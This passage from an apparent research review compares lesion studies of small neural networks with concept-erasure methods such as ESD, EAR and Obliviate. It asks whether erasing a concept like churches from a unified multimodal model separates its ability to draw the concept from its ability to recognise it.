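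However, a large network might have separate parts and still show no double dissociation. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network of 400 units in which 100 do long multiplication and another 100 do long division. Removing five units at random would miss the division group about 24% of the time. Removing 50 would miss it about once in five million attempts, so damage on that scale would almost always impair both tasks. Erasure methods target a particular concept, so they could uncover a real separation that random damage would miss. They could also succeed by disabling a few unusually influential weights, as in the small networks.

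### Frequency can imitate structure

In a network that Marchman described in 1993, damage hurt regular verbs more than irregular ones, which seemed to contradict the rule that regular items survive damage better. The network had 45 hidden units and had learned the past tenses of English verbs. Bullinaria attributes the result to the training, in which irregular verbs appeared up to 15 times as often as regular ones. Frequent practice strengthens an item much as consistency does, so the irregular verbs had become more robust.

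Bullinaria tested the explanation on a network with 10 input, 100 hidden and 10 output units, which learned 200 regular items and 20 irregular ones. He varied the frequency of the irregular items relative to the regular ones over five orders of magnitude, and could make either kind more robust. At a ratio of about 30, light damage destroyed mostly regular items and heavy damage destroyed mostly irregular ones. The amount of damage at which this switched depended on whether he removed hidden units or connections. By choosing the right amount of each kind of damage, he obtained a full double dissociation in a network without modules. A single shared resource could not produce this result, but his network had two influences on robustness and he damaged it in two ways.

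This is an exception to what Bullinaria and Chater concluded in 1995. Bullinaria wonders whether such a careful balance is natural. It may be in language, where the irregular words that remain are mostly common ones because rare ones tend to become regular or disappear.

Bullinaria regards his disagreement with Plaut as one of terminology. He accepts that damage at Plaut's two sites has opposite effects, and questions only whether the sites should be called modules. Because authors define "module" so differently, he suggests dropping the word. That seems a fair answer to the two-site result, but it doesn't explain why random damage at one site could produce either pattern. Small network size may be the reason. Plaut's intermediate layers had only 10 units each. In the simpler network that Malharin and colleagues used, a word activates at most four letter units, so each supplies a large share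 of the direct signal to a meaning unit. Both networks are probably too small by Bullinaria's standard, and it is unclear whether their single-site double dissociations would occur in larger networks.

### A circuit that does have parts

The memory circuit that Chater and Ganis damaged is misleading for a different reason. They cut wires, fixed the output of gates at 0 or 1, made gates pass on one input unchanged, and short-circuited the gates that invert a signal. These lesions pointed to separate modules for repeating and holding a signal.

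Shallice's account of damage assumes that a single number can describe how much of each module remains. That is not enough for an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. Damage could in theory turn it into any of the 16 possible two-input gates. Two of these may get the same proportion of cases wrong yet have completely different effects on the circuit, so the amount of damage does not determine which task fails. The performance curves used earlier to explain resource artefacts depend on the same simplification, so they are a poor guide when two edits change the same weights in different ways.

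Some lesions made the circuit do things it had never done when intact. One lesion made it output the opposite of each signal it should have repeated, and alternate endlessly between the two signals when it should have held one. An investigator who assumed that damage only takes parts away would find this hard to explain.

### What the removed units had been doing

Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, checked lesion results against what each unit did in the intact network. They trained 20 networks, each with 16 hidden units, on Bullinaria and Chater's rule-and-exception task, then removed each hidden unit on its own. In an average network, about five removals hurt performance on the exceptions more, and four hurt performance on the rule more. Another five hurt both about equally, and two or three had no effect.

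They examined one network in detail. Ten of its units each tracked a single digit of the input, and removing any of them reduced performance on the rule more than on the exceptions. Three others responded to the exception strings, and removing them had the opposite effect. The remaining three had no clear role, and removing them did little harm. The variance of a unit's activity, which is high when the unit responds strongly to some inputs and hardly at all to others, accounted for 78% of the variation in errors. In this network, dissociations were a fairly good guide to which units had specialised. But the network is the same size as the one Bullinaria and Chater thought too small, and a larger one might not depend so heavily on individual units.

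The lesions were a less reliable guide to what each unit did on a second task, in which networks with nine hidden units judged four kinds of logical argument. Removing one unit caused 192 errors on "not both" arguments and none on the others. Removing another caused 96 errors on each of the two kinds of "if … then" argument and none on "not both" arguments. But the "if … then" unit also responded to "not both" arguments when it was active, so the errors alone do not show that each unit served only one form of argument. The network could apparently judge "not both" arguments without that unit's contribution.

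If a model still names churches after an erasure edit, the edited weights may have helped it name them before the edit, with other weights now sufficient on their own. The type of unit also affected how closely the variance of a unit's activity tracked total errors. In the logic network with the double dissociation, whose units respond only to a narrow range of input, this variance accounted for 81% of the variation in total errors. In a network of ordinary sigmoid units, it accounted for 13%, which was not statistically significant. These figures are rough because each network had only nine units.

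### The kind of damage can change the answer

In 1995, Bullinaria and Chater compared several ways of damaging a network and found they had much the same effect. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, tested this finding on a model of how people store knowledge about objects, in which units for names, verbal descriptions and visual features all connect to a central hub. Patients with brain damage from herpes encephalitis often name living things worse than artefacts, while semantic dementia, a progressive loss of knowledge about things, usually affects both. Lambon Ralph and colleagues proposed in 2007 that the kind of damage explains the difference. In their simulations, cutting connections impaired both categories equally, while adding noise to the weights impaired animals more.

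Guest and colleagues trained 20 networks on each of two sets of 48 items. One set came with the model's software, and they generated the other from a template in the model's original description. They damaged every network in four ways, at 21 levels of severity, with ten attempts at each level. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the area between the naming curves for artefacts and animals. Positive values mean the damaged networks named artefacts better. Values are best compared along a row, because each kind of damage has its own scale.

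| Damage | Items from the software | Items from the template |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting connections | −0.001 to +0.007 | −0.022 to −0.016 |
| Adding noise to weights | +0.068 to +0.079 | +0.014 to +0.026 |
| Removing hub units | +0.001 to +0.014 | −0.019 to −0.006 |
| Shrinking all weights | +0.007 to +0.014 | −0.017 to −0.011 |

With the software's items, the networks reproduced the 2007 result. With the template's items, cutting connections hurt performance on artefacts more than on animals, and adding noise did the reverse. The same networks thus showed opposite dissociations even though both kinds of damage were applied across all the connections, so opposite deficits need not come from damage to different places.

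To check whether the results depended on the particular template items, Guest and colleagues generated 20 versions of them. The results for cutting connections and adding noise generally held. The results for removing units and shrinking weights varied so much that their averages were within one standard deviation of zero, so the lower right part of the table is less reliable.

The two sets of items look very similar. In both, animals resemble each other more than they resemble artefacts, and they have more features than artefacts, which average 25 or 26. But animals average about 42 features in the software's set and 36 in the template set, and they are slightly more alike in the software's set. Guest and colleagues conclude that such statistical properties interact with the type of damage. In a second model, which simulates everyday sequences of actions, every kind of damage except shrinking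 the weights had equivalent effects. So the type of damage sometimes makes no difference, but researchers cannot assume this without testing it.

### Working rules for damaging a model

These results suggest that anyone who erases churches from a unified model should repeat the erasure many times, with different random starting points and training prompts, and plot the naming and drawing scores of every run. If most runs lower both scores and one run spares naming, that run is probably from the tail of the distribution. The analysis should treat each run or concept as one observation, since errors on similar photographs tend to occur together.

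Researchers should also vary the method and site of the edit. Since the church edit changed the first five layers of Janus-Pro, a researcher could try the same training in later layers, or add noise to the weights that the original edit changed. If naming survives in every case, the result is less likely to come from a quirk of one method. Any further training needs a separate test, because Bullinaria and Chater found that retraining a damaged network could create, remove or reverse a dissociation when the network was barely large enough for its task. Many erasure procedures train the model to keep its other abilities, so it would help to compare versions with and without that training.

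Comparisons between concepts require matched items. If churches are common in the training data and windmills are rare, the edited model may keep churches and lose windmills for that reason alone. Frequency could also differ between tasks, since a model may have been trained far more on describing churches than on drawing them. Researchers without access to the training data can at least choose control concepts that the original model names and draws about as well as churches, including on difficult examples.

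Finally, a model with billions of weights can still behave like a small network if only a few of its units matter for the concept. Researchers can check for this with Bullinaria's ratio by measuring how much each edited unit contributes to the signals that later layers receive. If a handful of units account for most of the effect, the dissociation may reveal little beyond the importance of those units. It would also help to record whether the same units are active when the original model names a church in a photograph. If they are, naming may have used them before the edit, even if the model can still name churches without them.

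## How far the two abilities differ before anything is erased

An edit can only remove an ability the model had, so the first step is to measure how well the intact model recognises and draws each candidate concept. Many unified models are much better at one than the other, which limits the concepts a researcher can use and affects how a later loss can be interpreted.

### Choosing concepts the model both recognises and draws

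A weak baseline makes a loss hard to detect. If the original model draws a windmill correctly in 10% of attempts, it will fail 20 times in a row about 12% of the time, even without any edit. If it succeeds in 90% of attempts, 20 failures in a row can hardly be chance. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the original model drew churches reliably enough to make a loss detectable, but they reported no matching baseline for recognition.

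Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, screened for concepts that models did not know. They began with about 2,000 little-known landmarks, celebrities and organisms, and collected more than ten photographs of each. They asked each model to identify the subject in five of the photographs and to draw it from its name, then kept about 100 that the models failed to recognise or draw. A researcher studying erasure could run the same screen but keep the concepts that the model can both recognise and draw.

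The same team took its familiar objects, such as boats and cameras, from GenEval, an image generation benchmark. It assumed that models with high GenEval scores had learned these objects. That is probably safe for a boat, but a model can score well on average and still draw one object badly, so it is better to check each concept.

The screen can make an ability appear to decline when it hasn't. Suppose a researcher keeps every concept that the model draws correctly in at least nine of ten attempts. A concept with a true success rate of 70% will pass about 15% of the time. In the next ten attempts, the model will draw it correctly about seven times on average, and if the researcher edited the model in between, the decline will look like an effect of the edit. To avoid this, the researcher can select concepts with one set of prompts and photographs and measure the baseline with another.

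The baseline also depends on how hard the requests are. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Turning Internal Gap into Self-Improvement*, had six unified models draw from prompts and then asked each model whether its own image matched the prompt. The models rarely rejected their images of simple things such as a cat, but they rejected more images when the prompt involved an unstated physical rule, as with ice at 60 °C. VILA-U rejected 58% of its images. A stronger outside model agreed with most of the rejections, so the rejected images usually did fail to match the prompt. Han and colleagues recommend grouping prompts by difficulty. In an erasure study, this would mean keeping separate baselines for "a church" and "a church reflected in a lake", because the model may draw the first reliably and the second hardly ever.

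### What GapEval measures

GapEval, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, compares the two abilities most directly. Each of its 646 questions has two versions, one that calls for a text answer and one that calls for an image. One question asks which animal is common in cancer research because of its genetic similarity to humans, and the model must either write "mouse" or draw one. The questions cover world knowledge, counting, reasoning, and following instructions to change a picture. Wang and colleagues sampled ten text answers and ten images per question.

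GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, marked each answer right or wrong using a reference answer. It agreed with human markers on 92% of a separate set of 200 answers. Wang and colleagues also recomputed the gap scores with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.97, which suggests that the ranking of models doesn't depend much on the judge. However, the 92% combines text and image answers, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5-mini was equally accurate on both. The marking rules for world knowledge also differ, because a text answer needs only the core information, while an image also fails if it is nearly identical to the reference picture.

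These are the world-knowledge results for some of the models, as percentages of answers marked correct:

| Model | Text | Image | Both | Gap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniWorld-V1 | 93.28 | 92.74 | 87.84 | 12.60 |
| BAGEL | 88.17 | 58.50 | 52.24 | 56.67 |
| OneCAT | 88.26 | 62.92 | 57.14 | 33.14 |
| OmniGen2 | 86.22 | 35.54 | 29.93 | 81.57 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 95.91 | 68.03 | 66.67 | 44.45 |

UniWorld-V1 does about equally well in text and in images, and the half-point difference is far too small to interpret given the judge's accuracy. BAGEL answers many more questions correctly in text than in images. The "both" column matters most for an erasure study. Of the questions BAGEL answers correctly in text, it also answers only about 59% correctly in images, so a researcher who selected concepts by recognition alone would include many that BAGEL never drew well.

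BAGEL's ability to recognize a concept may not help predict whether it can draw that concept. BAGEL succeeds in both text and images 52.2% of the time, close to the 51.6% (0.8817 × 0.5850) expected if the two were unrelated. Random variation between samples would make any real link look weaker, and a link is harder to detect when the text score is already 88%. Still, the result is a good reason to test both abilities on every concept.

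Neither the mouse question nor the one about where Christians worship tests whether a model can identify anything in a photograph. GapEval shows that the two outputs often differ, but it can't replace testing the model on photographs of the concept the researcher plans to erase.

### How the gap score can mislead

The gap score comes from item response theory, a method for estimating ability and difficulty from test results. For each AI model, the method estimates an ability θ in text and another in images. Each type of answer also has a difficulty β, and the probability of a correct answer is

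$$P_{\text{text}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{\text{text}}-\beta_{\text{text}})}}, \qquad P_{\text{image}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{\text{image}}-\beta_{\text{image}})}}$$

The difference between the abilities becomes a number G between 0 and 1, which Wang and colleagues then adjust:

$$G = \frac{|\theta_{\text{text}}-\theta_{\text{image}}|}{1+|\theta_{\text{text}}-\theta_{\text{image}}|}, \qquad \ln\frac{G'}{1-G'} = \ln\frac{G}{1-G} + 2f - 2s$$

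Here f is the share of cases in which the model fails in both forms, s is the share in which it succeeds in both, and the gap score is G′ on a scale from 0 to 100. The adjustment lowers the gap score of models that succeed in both forms and raises it for those that fail in both. The effect can be large. For example, suppose two invented models have the same difference in ability, G = 0.5. One that fails in both forms 90% of the time and never succeeds in both has a gap score of 86, while one that succeeds in both 90% of the time and never fails in both has a score of 14.

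Wang and colleagues note that some weak models have small gaps only because they fail at both tasks, and the penalty is there to account for these floor effects. Each counting question, for example, presents a picture of two kinds of object, such as three ducks and two birds, and asks the model to swap the numbers. OneCAT gets 9.00% right in text and 9.75% in images. These scores are nearly equal, but they are so low that they give little evidence about whether the two abilities are connected. With the penalty, OneCAT's gap score is 62. Emu3.5's is 93, although it scores only 3% in text and 0% in images.

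A high gap score can therefore mean that a model is much better at one task or that it is bad at both. The score also doesn't show which task is stronger, because the formula uses the absolute difference. On the instruction-following questions, BAGEL does better in images (75.74%) than in text (59.15%), the reverse of its world-knowledge result. The separate success rates are much more useful than the gap score for choosing concepts.

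### The older claim that models create better than they understand

Results like BAGEL's on world knowledge seem to contradict an influential claim from 2023. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposes that generative models can produce expert-like work without a matching ability to understand it. The claim is relative to people, however. If g stands for performance at generation and u for performance at understanding on a task t, the hypothesis is

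$$g(\text{human},t)=g(\text{model},t) \;\Rightarrow\; u(\text{human},t)-u(\text{model},t)>\epsilon$$

A person who could produce work as good as the model's would understand such work noticeably better than the model does. This can be true even if the model is better at understanding than at generation.

The image experiments also used separate systems for the two abilities. Midjourney drew the pictures. Versions of CLIP and OpenCLIP, which score how well an image matches a text, chose the better match from two pictures. The table gives the success rates on four sets of prompts, showing only the best version of CLIP or OpenCLIP for each set.

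| Prompts | Midjourney drawing | Best model choosing | People choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 85.0% | 87.5% | 92.9% |
| PaintSkill | 80.4% | 85.4% | 99.3% |
| T2ICompBench | 71.2% | 88.0% | 97.0% |
| DrawBench | 62.6% | 84.5% | 100% |

The models chose the correct picture more often than Midjourney drew one. The two rates are only loosely comparable, because guessing between two pictures is right 50% of the time, while Midjourney had four attempts at each prompt and needed only one to succeed. The paradox depends on the comparison with people, who chose better than the models did. Nobody measured how well people draw, because asking them for detailed images was impractical, so it is an assumption that an average person could not match Midjourney's style.

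The evidence is more direct for text tasks, where GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did better than people at generation and worse than people at choosing the right answer on 10 of 13 datasets. But none of these experiments tested whether one model could both draw a concept and recognise it.

Later work on unified models mostly found the opposite asymmetry. Han and colleagues traced most mismatches to weak drawing, and GapEval's world-knowledge scores are higher for text in every unified model. Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, found an exception when a model has to describe a picture from memory. They asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters and, separately, to describe them. The descriptions failed 45% of the requirements on a checklist of details, and the drawings failed about 6%.

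The effect also appeared in Janus-Pro and a smaller model, Harmon, after each was taught to draw 600 invented people from their names. The models drew the faces accurately, but when asked in text about a person's eye colour or hair, they did little better than guessing. Training changed only the shared backbone, so the difference did not come from storing the faces in a separate image decoder.

Whether a model seems better at understanding or at generation therefore depends on the test. A model can recognise a poster it is shown much more easily than it can describe one from memory. A researcher who tested understanding only by asking for such descriptions could conclude that the model understood a concept badly before any edit, even though it would readily name the concept in a photograph.

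### Teaching a fact through one task

A difference in scores does not show that a model stores its knowledge for the two tasks separately. Wang and colleagues tried to test whether it does by training Show-o, OmniGen2 and BAGEL on one task and measuring their performance on both. In one experiment, they taught the models the roughly 100 unfamiliar things from their screening. In another, they swapped the names of about 50 pairs of familiar objects, so that a picture of a boat went with the word "car" and a picture of a car with "boat". For each thing, they wrote ten questions about its pictures and ten captions for the models to draw from.

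The models learned the task they were trained on, but little of that learning carried over to the other task. After the swaps, BAGEL and OmniGen2 scored 0.62 and 0.56 on understanding when trained on it, and their generation was almost unchanged. Show-o scored 0.89 on generation when trained on it, with little effect on its understanding. The pattern was similar but milder for the unfamiliar things. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two abilities rely on distinct representations of knowledge.

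That conclusion goes further than the results allow. Naming requires the model to go from a picture to a word, and drawing requires the reverse. Even text-only language models often learn "A is B" but cannot produce "B is A", a failure known as the reversal curse. It would be odd to infer from this that they store knowledge separately for each direction. With ten examples per object, training may also have changed only the model's last step, from a recognised boat to the word "car", leaving most of its knowledge of boats unchanged.

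Some of the measurements are also hard to compare. For unfamiliar things, GPT-5-mini judged text answers right or wrong, while drawings were scored on their similarity to reference images. BAGEL needed a different procedure because training it on understanding alone left it unable to generate images at all, so Wang and colleagues mixed in the standard training data for both tasks. This matters for erasure studies because a model's failure to draw churches could reflect a general loss of image generation rather than the erasure of that concept.

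Slow learning may partly explain the gap. In the swap experiment, Show-o's understanding score reached about 0.8 within a few thousand training steps, while its generation score rose slowly and eventually came close to that level. A test partway through training would therefore exaggerate the difference. But slow learning does not fully explain why training on one task barely changed the score on the other.

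Another explanation is that the model has the knowledge but can't easily use it for the other task. In *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025) taught BAGEL's language side about fictional people, including details such as a favourite fruit. When asked to draw a person or that person's favourite fruit, BAGEL was right 10% of the time, or 63% when it first reasoned in writing. It therefore had the knowledge, though it may only have been able to use it by turning the request into an easier one, such as "draw strawberries".

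Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, found a similar obstacle on a larger scale. They applied 2,971 edits to facts, such as making apples blue, to three unified models through text. Up to about 92% of the edits succeeded in text, on a lenient test that checked only the answer's first token, but at most 18.5% of the images showed the new fact. Having the models reason in writing before drawing helped in every combination of model and editing method, by up to 18.6 percentage points. They suggest that the signal from the edit is too weak, or points in the wrong direction, by the time it reaches the part of the model that generates images.

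Knowledge learned through drawing can be just as hard to reach in text. In *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) taught three models 350 invented facts, such as the number on a fictional player's shirt, through drawing alone. One of the models, SenseNova-U1, drew the right number 88% of the time but never gave it in text. Across all seven kinds of fact, it averaged 61% accuracy in images and 20% in text, where guessing would give about 16%.

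Li and colleagues then taught the models to answer questions about half of the facts and tested them on the other half. SenseNova-U1's text score rose to 28%. GLM-Omni's score rose from 15% to 27% when the training examples combined drawing and answering, and to 41% when it could also draw the object before answering the test question. The models had seen the tested facts only in images, so some of what they learned by drawing must have been available for answering. Still, no model could give the right shirt number in text alone for the tested half.

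Larger training runs also suggest that the two abilities are not completely separate. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports experiments that began with 50 billion tokens of image-generation data and added up to 200 billion tokens of image-understanding data. The models became markedly better at drawing, although they also had more training in total. Adding generation data had little overall effect on understanding. But when Han and colleagues trained Janus-Pro to draw better, it also became better at spotting images that did not match their prompts, on five of six kinds of task. *Cross-Task Generalization Between Understanding and Generation in Unified Vision-Language Models* (2025) attributes such mixed results to differences in visual representation, architecture, scale and training data.

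On balance, poor access seems a better explanation than fully separate knowledge, though the two are hard to distinguish in any one experiment. Training on one task often leaves the other nearly unchanged, even when the model can connect what it learned to both. Under either explanation, an erasure edit that trains a model not to draw churches would probably leave it able to name them.

### Which ability breaks more easily

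The two abilities may also differ in how well they survive training on other things. Wang and colleagues (a different team from GapEval's) tested this in their continual-learning study, where they taught four models to draw 19 new concepts one after another. They also trained the models on a sequence of seven understanding tasks, including medical questions, satellite images and captioning, and checked how much the models retained of the earlier tasks at the end.

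For drawing, they tracked the first of the 19 concepts as the models learned the other 18. The scores in the table are automatic ratings, from 0 to 1, of how well each image matched its description. The last column gives the loss on ordinary drawing requests after the seven understanding tasks, on the same rating scaled from 0 to 100.

| Model | Average loss on earlier understanding tasks | Score for the first drawn concept | Loss in ordinary drawing |
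|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 10.4 points | 0.46 → 0.06 | 5.8 points |
| OmniDiffusion | 7.2 points | 0.33 → 0.05 | 1.0 point |
| Janus-Pro | 10.1 points | 0.58 → 0.06 | 0.2 points or less |
| BAGEL | 4.7 points | 0.81 → 0.09 | 0.2 points or less |

The first drawn concept lost 84% to 90% of its score in every model, while understanding fell much less. Wang and colleagues conclude that generation is more fragile. BAGEL's separate experts did not prevent this loss, because all 19 concepts went into the same generation expert. BAGEL's images still looked fairly plausible, and their quality score fell only from 0.86 to 0.49, but they no longer showed the right subject.

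The comparison is uneven, however. The models learned each drawn concept from only a few images, while the understanding tasks had large training sets. A percentage fall in an image rating is also not equivalent to a loss of points in accuracy. In the last column, ordinary drawing survived well, at least when the further training was in understanding. The 84% to 90% fall therefore concerns newly taught concepts and is no reason to expect the same for churches, which a model has drawn since its original training.

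How easily a model loses understanding also depends on how recently it learned something. Janus-Pro lost 17.3 points on a task where training had raised its score by 45.8, but only 0.1 on a task where it had gained 1.6. Newly learned understanding and generation both seem easy to overwrite, which is a reason to choose familiar concepts for erasure. An invented concept has the advantage of a known training history, but almost any further training might destroy the model's ability to draw it.

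There is still some sign that drawing suffers more from training on understanding than the reverse. Chameleon's score for drawing the new concepts fell 16.5 points after training on the understanding tasks, while its understanding score fell only 3.6 points after training on drawing. Janus-Pro's drawing score fell 4.5 points, and its understanding score barely changed. The understanding tasks involved much more data, so training on them may simply have disturbed the models more.

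If drawing breaks more easily than naming, a resource artefact becomes more likely, since slight damage to something both tasks use could ruin drawing but leave naming intact. The risk is greater when drawing is already weaker before erasure, as it is in BAGEL on world knowledge, because a small disturbance may be enough to make many acceptable drawings wrong.

A sham edit would help measure this risk. The researcher trains another copy of the original model on unrelated images, changing the same layers with the same number of steps and learning rate as the real edit. If this copy also gets worse at drawing churches but can still name them, at least part of the apparent dissociation comes from the fragility of drawing. If it draws churches as well as before, fragility is a less likely explanation for the loss after the real edit, although the real edit may have disturbed the model more than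 the sham did.

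## Erasing a concept from the image output

Output-side erasure stops a model from drawing one concept. Most methods train the model to match targets computed from the predictions of a frozen copy of the original. They differ in how they compute the targets and in which weights they allow to change. The choice of weights largely determines whether a later test of understanding can be informative.

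### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) introduced an early method of this kind, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. They applied it to Stable Diffusion, an image generator that gives no text answers. ESD needs only the concept's name, not example images.

At each step, a diffusion model predicts the noise in a half-finished image. It can make this prediction with the prompt "church" or with no prompt, and the difference between the two predictions is what the word contributes. Normal image generation exaggerates that difference to make the picture fit the prompt better. ESD trains the model to reverse it:

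$$\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t,c,t)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)\big]$$

Here x_t is the half-finished image at step t, c is the name of the concept, and ε is the predicted noise. The frozen copy has weights θ*, and the edited copy has weights θ. η sets the strength of the erasure, and the arrow means training moves the left side toward the right side. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that at one point in the image the frozen copy predicts 0.30 without a prompt and 0.50 with "church". The word adds 0.20, so with η = 1 the target is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10.

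In each training step, the edited copy partly denoises an image from the prompt "church". The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that image twice, with and without the prompt. These two predictions determine a target, and training adjusts the edited copy's weights slightly to bring its own prediction closer to that target. Gandikota and colleagues repeated this step 1,000 times.

The formula comes from a statement about probabilities. The aim is a new model that produces an image x with probability

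$$P_{\theta}(x)\;\propto\;\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

where P(c | x) is how strongly the image suggests the concept, according to the original model. By Bayes' rule, P(c | x) is proportional to P(x | c)/P(x), which is why the training target contains the difference between a prediction with the prompt and one without it.

Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, each from a separate copy of the model. On average, a classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of images, down from 78.2% before the edit. Churches fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, because the edited model sometimes left out the cross but kept the building. The edits also made the other nine objects harder to recognise, lowering their average from 78.2% to 63.2%. Stronger erasure does more of this damage. When they erased nudity, raising the strength setting η from 1 to 10 removed 92%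 of it instead of 83%, but the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects grew from 7% to 34%.

They also found that the effect depends on which weights are edited. In Stable Diffusion, the prompt influences the picture through cross-attention layers, while other layers help to form a car whether or not the prompt contains the word "car". Editing only the cross-attention layers mostly affected prompts that named the concept. Editing the other layers removed the concept's look more generally, and they used this version for objects. Editing only cross-attention may do little more than break the link between a word and a picture, so it seems less likely to disturb recognition.

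*Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) sorts later diffusion methods by whether they change the text encoder, cross-attention or the network that removes the noise. Janus-Pro doesn't fit neatly into these categories because its backbone both interprets the request and predicts the image.

### EAR and its token windows

Autoregressive models predict tokens, so they have no noise prediction for ESD to correct. Fan and colleagues tried the obvious adaptation on Janus-Pro, applying ESD at random positions in the image. Parts of the images lost their coherence, and erasing "nudity" had no effect on prompts that said "naked". A token covers only a small patch, and most patches in a picture of a church show sky, grass or plain wall. Changing the predictions for those patches damages the picture without removing the church. Each token also depends on the ones before it,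 so an early disturbance affects the rest of the image.

Fan and colleagues' own method, EAR, uses pairs of prompts. One prompt describes a scene with a church, and the other describes the same scene with something else in its place. They generated the pairs with several language models, then discarded any pair for which Janus-Pro failed to draw a church from the first prompt or drew one from the second.

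The frozen copy processes both prompts, and the edited copy processes only the one that mentions a church. EAR divides the image tokens into consecutive groups, called windows, and computes a loss for each window W:

$$L_W=\sum_{k\in W}\big\lVert h_k^{\text{edited}}-h_k^{\text{substitute}}\big\rVert^2$$

Here h_k is the internal vector that guides the prediction of the k-th image token. The first vector comes from the edited copy with the church prompt, and the second from the frozen copy with the substitute prompt. Training makes the two more alike, so asking for a church comes to have the same effect as asking for an open field. If L_W is below 0.05, EAR skips the update because the two prompts already produce nearly the same result in that part of the image.

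The best window length was 48 tokens for churches, 24 for Van Gogh's style and 100 for nudity. Training took only 50 steps, each with a new prompt. Fan and colleagues chose to change five layers of the backbone, because changing four was not enough to erase a concept and changing eight or ten damaged unrelated concepts.

Their description leaves some details unclear. They give an idealised target that, like ESD's, pushes away from the concept, but the window loss above only pulls toward the substitute. They refer to the "first five" layers in one place and the "top 5" in another. They also say in one place that they train every part of those layers, and in another that they train mainly the attention weights. Anyone repeating the edit should check the published code, because early and late layers may contribute differently to recognition.

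EAR cut churches from 100% of images to 11% and Van Gogh's style from 100% to 8%. Both starting rates may be 100% partly because the filter removed prompts that had failed. Nudity was harder to erase. Its rate fell from 57.7% to 24.8% on 1,539 prompts, many of which only hinted at it. Image quality also fell. FID, a statistical distance between generated and reference images on which lower is better, rose from 25.4 to 29.6 after the church edit and to 50.4 after the nudity edit. Fan and colleagues report no measure of understanding for the Van Gogh and nudity edits either.

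### Obliviate and the shared image prefix

Shakibania and colleagues argue that comparing predictions from separately generated images makes the training target unstable. By the 500th token, one copy of the model may be drawing a drinks can and the other a tabletop, so the difference between their predictions reflects much more than the concept. In a trial on Liquid, this kind of training ruined the model's images well before it removed the Coca-Cola logo.

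Their method, Obliviate, makes both predictions from the same image tokens. The frozen copy first draws a complete image from the target prompt. It then goes through that image's tokens twice, with the prompt and without it, and scores every possible next token at each position. The target scores are

$$z_{\text{target}}^{(k)}=z_{\theta^*}(\hat{x}_{<k},\varnothing)-\eta\,\big[z_{\theta^*}(\hat{x}_{<k},c)-z_{\theta^*}(\hat{x}_{<k},\varnothing)\big]$$

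where x̂ with the subscript "<k" means the image tokens before position k, c is the target prompt and ∅ is an empty one. This is ESD's formula with token scores in place of noise.

An invented example with three visual codes and η = 2 shows the effect at one position:

| | Red | Green | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the prompt | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Score without the prompt | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Target score | −2 | 1 | 4 |
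| Original probability with the prompt | 91% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Target probability | 0.2% | 4.7% | 95% |

The prompt made red more likely and grey less likely, so the target makes red less likely and grey more likely. The prompt had no effect on the score for green, so the target leaves that score unchanged.

The edited copy learns to match these probabilities at all N positions:

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\sum_{v}p_{\text{target}}^{(k)}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{target}}^{(k)}(v)}{p_{\theta}^{(k)}(v)}$$

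The inner sum, taken over every visual code v, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ. The usual alternative, cross-entropy, trains the model toward a single chosen token, but many visual codes look nearly alike, so the choice among them can be arbitrary. On Liquid, the two losses erased nudity about equally well, but FID rose from 14.2 to 23.2 with cross-entropy and to 15.4 with KL divergence.

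Training on the whole sequence also speeds up the erasure. Shakibania and colleagues saw erasure within 20 steps when they trained on every position together, but none in the first 40 steps when they trained on one position at a time.

They tested the method most successfully on the Coca-Cola logo. Three vision-language models voted on whether each image contained it:

| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | EAR | Obliviate |
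|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | 94.60% | 14.21% | Not tested | 5.22% |
| Emu3-Gen | 98.74% | 64.03% | Not tested | 4.14% |
| Janus-Pro | 87.77% | 32.19% | 85.61% | 0.18% |

Ordinary fine-tuning here means training the model to respond to a prompt containing the concept with an image made from a prompt without it. Under a stricter judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the logo's detection rate was lower for the original images but also fell, from 74.8% to 2.5% on Liquid and from 64.0% to 1.1% on Janus-Pro. Obliviate was much less effective on gore, reducing the detection rate on Janus-Pro only from 94.7% to 77.8%.

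EAR's failure on the logo is surprising, given how well it removed churches. Shakibania and colleagues trained it with Fan and colleagues' published code, but they may not have used the best settings, since a competing team has less reason to look for them and EAR is sensitive to window length. EAR may also work better on large objects than on small marks. Either way, a researcher who uses EAR should confirm that the model has stopped drawing the concept before testing anything else.

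### How much depends on the training prompt

Obliviate's result also depends heavily on the wording of the target prompt. Shakibania and colleagues trained one version on the phrase "Coca-Cola logo" and another on a longer description of flowing white script on a red background, which also included the brand name. Detection afterward was:

| Model | Short phrase | Long description |
|---|---|---|
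| Liquid | 5.22% | 54.50% |
| Emu3-Gen | 4.14% | 91.19% |
| Janus-Pro | 0.18% | 19.60% |

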